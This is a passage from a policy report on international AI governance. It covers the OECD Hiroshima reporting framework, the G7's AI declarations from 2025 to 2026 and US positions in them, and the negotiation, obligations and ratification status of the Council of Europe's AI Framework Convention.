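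### What the reports are worth

The OECD found in its analysis of the first round that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test their systems, and that larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices. However, the analysis relied on the companies' own accounts. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, pointed out that the reports varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure, and that companies cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If EU legislation does influence them, a voluntary report may partly describe how a company complies with a binding law.

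Better evidence on quality comes from a study of companies' safety frameworks, which are their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study did not score the Hiroshima reports, but if a company answers the OECD by citing its safety framework, its answer has the same gaps as the framework.

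Critics object that nobody audits the reports. The OECD's rules partly address this by letting it ask a company for non-public supporting information and delist a company it finds has reported falsely or acted inconsistently with its report. But OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, so they would probably learn of a false one only from a journalist, a whistleblower or a regulator. The penalty would be losing a listing that the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

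A stronger defence is that outsiders can hold companies to what they publish. Under American law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a published claim about safeguards could become evidence. Voluntary reporting also brings in companies that might refuse an audit. Version 2.0 should make answers easier to compare, since it replaces many open-ended questions with multiple-choice ones. But none of this shows whether the answers are true, so the reports are best read as a record of what companies claim about themselves.

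### What the United States has agreed to in the G7 since 2025

G7 leaders and ministers adopt declarations by consensus, so the United States shares responsibility for their wording. A chair's statement is the presidency's own account of a meeting and commits nobody else. The United States has accepted several declarations on AI since Trump returned to office, but the most ambitious ideas appear in statements by the chair.

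At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, G7 leaders issued a joint statement on AI and prosperity. According to CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity*, they pledged to work together to guide AI's responsible development and adoption, in order to raise growth and improve public services. Four months earlier, the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit statement. In Montréal that December, G7 ministers issued a declaration that presented AI mainly as a source of competitiveness (G7, 2025).

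The G7 digital ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026 contains the clearest American endorsement of the Hiroshima system. The ministers "commend" the revised reporting framework and call it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing together different approaches to AI risk. They only "acknowledge" the Hiroshima AI Process and "note" several French projects. Diplomats use these weaker verbs when a government will accept a mention of something but does not want to praise it.

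The ministers also recognised that AI systems can have design flaws and that malicious actors may use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They did not mention loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Their declaration refers to "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI, whereas the Hiroshima code had used "safe, secure and trustworthy". The text does not show who wanted the change, but it matches American practice, as the administration had dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025.

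AI's energy use was an obstacle to agreement with the United States, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). The G7 ministers accepted that AI will put growing pressure on electricity grids and promised to look for ways to preserve natural resources. They did not mention climate change or emissions.

At their summit in Evian, France, on 15–17 June 2026, the G7 leaders discussed AI more than they wrote about it. They adopted nine statements, none of them devoted to AI. The *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks and opportunities, and asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The United States agreed to these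 tasks, which amount to further discussion.

President Emmanuel Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, said the leaders had agreed to build a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. The growth statement does not mention this platform, so the claim rests on Macron's account of the discussion.

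Other governments had a pressing reason to want an agreement with Washington. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and that the company shut them down worldwide without notice. At Evian, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Such a scheme would suit the administration's preference for choosing its partners, and the administration would still control who gets access.

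In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). When the digital ministers met online on 20 October, with the United States taking part, France issued only a chair's statement on frontier AI. The statement described a high-level group as one option for improving coordination between the G7's existing digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-policy channels, but the ministers did not decide to create it.

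The chair's statement addressed loss of control, which the ministers had left out of their May declaration. France also wrote that members needed a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. But it attributed to its own presidency alone the view that frontier AI crosses borders and its risks are therefore "inherently global" (translated from the Japanese text quoted by 春夏冬), so the United States cannot fairly be cited as having agreed to that view.

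Nearly the same sentence appeared three weeks later in the Paris call for AI safety and security, a voluntary declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and accepted the need for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not the US government. This is weak evidence of US hostility to the call, because Canada and France were the only G7 countries to sign. The three American companies have still endorsed the kind of outside checking that the Hiroshima reports lack.

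### American participation in the OECD's AI work

The United States continues to support some of the OECD's practical work on AI. In the May 2026 declaration, it and the other G7 members welcomed the OECD's support for the reporting framework. They also planned talks, with OECD participation, on making AI risk assessments easier to compare. American and OECD representatives attended the October meeting. These G7 records do not show how active American delegates are in the OECD's own committees.

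The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda, including how much attention the Hiroshima AI Process receives. The reporting framework could continue without American sponsorship or a place on the G7 agenda, because the OECD runs it and companies file their reports directly.

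## Negotiating, signing and ratifying the Council of Europe treaty

The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention in September 2024. The United States has since neither ratified the treaty nor renounced its signature, so it has very few obligations under it.

### How an observer came to help write the treaty

The Council of Europe began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019, and a new committee took over in 2022 to negotiate one. The Council's governments opened the talks to non-European states that shared its values. Eleven joined, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Taking part gave these states the right to sign. Other non-members can join only by invitation, once the treaty is in force.

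The United States had no vote in the committee, but many European governments wanted a treaty with worldwide reach and would accept a weaker text to get it. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on seven anonymous interviews, found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. The Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, partly to set themselves apart from China. Congress had passed no general AI law, so American negotiators favoured broad principles and rules for the public sector.

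### The closed drafting group

In September 2022 the United States proposed that only potential parties to the treaty should sit in the group drafting it, which would exclude civil society and companies. Canada and the United Kingdom agreed. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states that the committee never formally approved the idea but that the minutes recorded it as approved. The Council of Europe's official *Meeting Report* (2023) treats it as a properly made decision.

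The news site Euractiv reported that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Its anonymous sources also alleged that Washington had pressured the Council's secretariat, according to Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. ICC independently reported the proposal, so the evidence for the pressure is weaker than the evidence for the proposal.

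Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, asked the committee in January 2023 to let them join the drafting group or at least observe it. Four member states supported closer observation. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, a critical article on Verfassungsblog, pointed out that civil society had taken part when the Council modernised its privacy convention.

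The committee's Swiss chair, Thomas Schneider, replied that involving outsiders had never meant opening every meeting to them. They could comment on drafts before and after each drafting session. Officials told Hoxtell that leaks had complicated the talks and that governments spoke more candidly in private.

The United Kingdom and the EU urged the committee to keep the group closed, and it did, so Europeans share responsibility for the American proposal. Those outside the group then had little time to comment on drafts, but they won some changes, including a requirement to assess AI's impact on human rights.

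### The disputes over companies and national security

The first draft covered only AI operated by the public sector, but several delegations wanted to cover companies too. The European Commission favoured applying the treaty to companies unless a state opted out. The United States would accept the treaty only if states had to opt in before it applied to companies other than contractors working for public bodies. Its negotiators argued that the executive branch lacked the legal authority to promise more.

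Talks stalled in January 2024 over whether the treaty should cover private companies, when the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The Commission argued that leaving companies out would undermine the treaty, and civil society groups said most of the risks come from how companies design and use AI. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly later regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain* reports.

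The critics had a good case, since companies build the most capable systems. But if the United States had signed a stronger text, it would have promised regulation that only Congress could enact.

On national security, the American position was closer to that of the civil society groups. Hoxtell reports that the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, so that a government such as China's could not join while exempting its own surveillance. The EU insisted on an exemption because its member states keep control of their own security, and the United States gave way. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption.

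This account of the American position relies on interviews with a government negotiator and a civil society representative. It is hard to check because the drafting sessions were confidential and the public records of the plenary meetings do not show states' positions (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

In a letter published by ARTICLE 19 as *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, dozens of organisations had called on negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. They won only the condition that exempt security activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

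### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe (2024) text sets out seven principles that each party must put into practice:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation, meaning supervised settings for testing new systems

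The treaty creates no new human rights. It requires parties to apply their existing obligations to AI, which it defines in the OECD's terms.

Suppose a government agency in a country that has joined the treaty uses AI to decide who receives welfare benefits. The government must have measures to identify and reduce the system's risks to human rights, monitor it in use and, where appropriate, test it before launch. The agency must document the system. Anyone refused benefits must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and must be able to complain to a competent authority. The treaty also requires the government to consider whether some uses of AI call for a ban or moratorium, but leaves that decision to the government.

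Each party must assign one or more independent domestic bodies to oversee compliance. The parties also meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations and discuss amendments. Each party reports to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference cannot fine or overrule a government, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

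Many of the treaty's duties include qualifications such as "as appropriate", and a government may meet them with existing laws or administrative measures. Stoyanova finds that the negotiations reduced the treaty's concrete protection, but argues that general wording does not necessarily weaken an obligation. European courts may give the wording more force by using the treaty to interpret human rights law, but the European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over the United States.

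### Article 3 and the choice on private companies

Article 3 sets out which activities the treaty covers:

| Activity | What a party must do |
|---|---|
| AI used by public authorities, or by private actors on their behalf | Apply the treaty |
| AI used by other private actors | Address the risks, by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures" |
| Protecting national security | Nothing under the treaty, on the understanding that the activity complies with international law |
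| Research on systems not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence | Nothing, as it falls outside the treaty |

The second row shows the compromise between the American and European positions. A party cannot ignore private companies, but it has wide discretion over what to do about them. The explanatory report allows voluntary measures and does not require new legislation, so if the United States joined, it could try to meet this duty with existing consumer law and company promises like those made at the White House in 2023.

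Each party must declare which option it has chosen, either when it signs or when it ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a government register, lists three such declarations as of 23 October 2026:

- Norway declared on signing that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors.
- Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025, without naming any.
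- The EU declared on ratifying in May 2026 that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors through its AI Act. The declaration covers those that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

The register lists no declaration by the United States. This breaks no rule, because a state can wait until ratification to make one.

### What the American signature means

Richard Verma, a deputy secretary of state, signed the treaty for the United States in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The US State Department (2024) said it set "a shared baseline for rights-respecting AI activities by governments" and codified principles the United States had long supported, such as accountability and privacy. The department's statement did not mention regulating private companies, which the United States had resisted.

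Under the customary law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must avoid acts that would defeat its object and purpose. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The duty does not require the United States to carry out the treaty, so American agencies need not set up complaint procedures or send reports to Strasbourg. It would be hard to call Trump's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI a breach, since even a full party can choose how to protect rights.

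The United States could become a party to the treaty in two ways, of which the usual one for a human rights treaty is to ratify it with the Senate's consent. The United States joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention this way in 2006, five years after signing it.

The other route is an executive agreement. The Framework Convention allows "acceptance or approval" as well as ratification, so a president could try to join without the Senate by arguing that existing American law was enough to comply. President Obama joined the Minamata Convention on mercury by executive agreement in 2013. A note from the American Society of International Law says that joining the AI treaty would require a legislative vote, but it does not consider an executive agreement. Senators would probably object if a president bypassed them on a human rights treaty.

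The treaty's ban on most reservations would make Senate consent harder to win. Senators have usually attached reservations to human rights treaties, but this one permits only a reservation that lets federal states take on obligations consistent with their division of power between central and regional governments. Even with that reservation, the treaty would apply in full to the US federal government.

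The administration could disown the signature simply by notifying the Council of Europe that the United States does not intend to become a party. Trump's first administration did this with the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States had signed in 2013. In July 2019 it told the UN that the United States would not join the treaty and that the signature no longer created any legal obligations.

There is no sign that either administration acted on the AI treaty after the signing. Biden did not send it to the Senate in his remaining four and a half months in office. The Dutch register lists no American ratification or renunciation. Hoxtell considers ratification under Trump highly unlikely.

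### When the treaty can enter into force

Albania became the treaty's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories are 15 of the Council's member states, the EU, and five non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 and is the only signatory to have done so (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty is not yet in force, although some websites describe it as if it were. Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council, must ratify it first. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 December 2026, for example, the three months would end on 10 March 2027 and the treaty would enter into force on 1 April.

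As of 23 October 2026, the EU was still the only party to have ratified the treaty. Even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. The three ratifications must therefore come from the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, or from members that sign later.

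### What American absence would change

The treaty can enter into force without the United States. American companies would still have to follow the AI Act when they do business in the EU, whether or not the United States joins the treaty. They could also face requirements when they supply AI to public authorities in other countries that join.

If the United States did not ratify the treaty, the effect at home would mainly be that federal agencies had no duty under it to offer remedies or manage risks. Abroad, the treaty would have a weaker claim to be a global standard, and other governments might see less reason to ratify it. The Conference of the Parties must adopt its rules of procedure within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and the United States would have no say in them. The parties could still share information about AI risks with the United States, since the treaty encourages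 them to involve non-parties.

If the United States stayed out of the treaty, Europe would have a text it had weakened partly to win American participation. The parties could later amend it to set stricter rules for companies. Every party would have to accept an amendment before it took effect, but the United States could not block one from outside the treaty.
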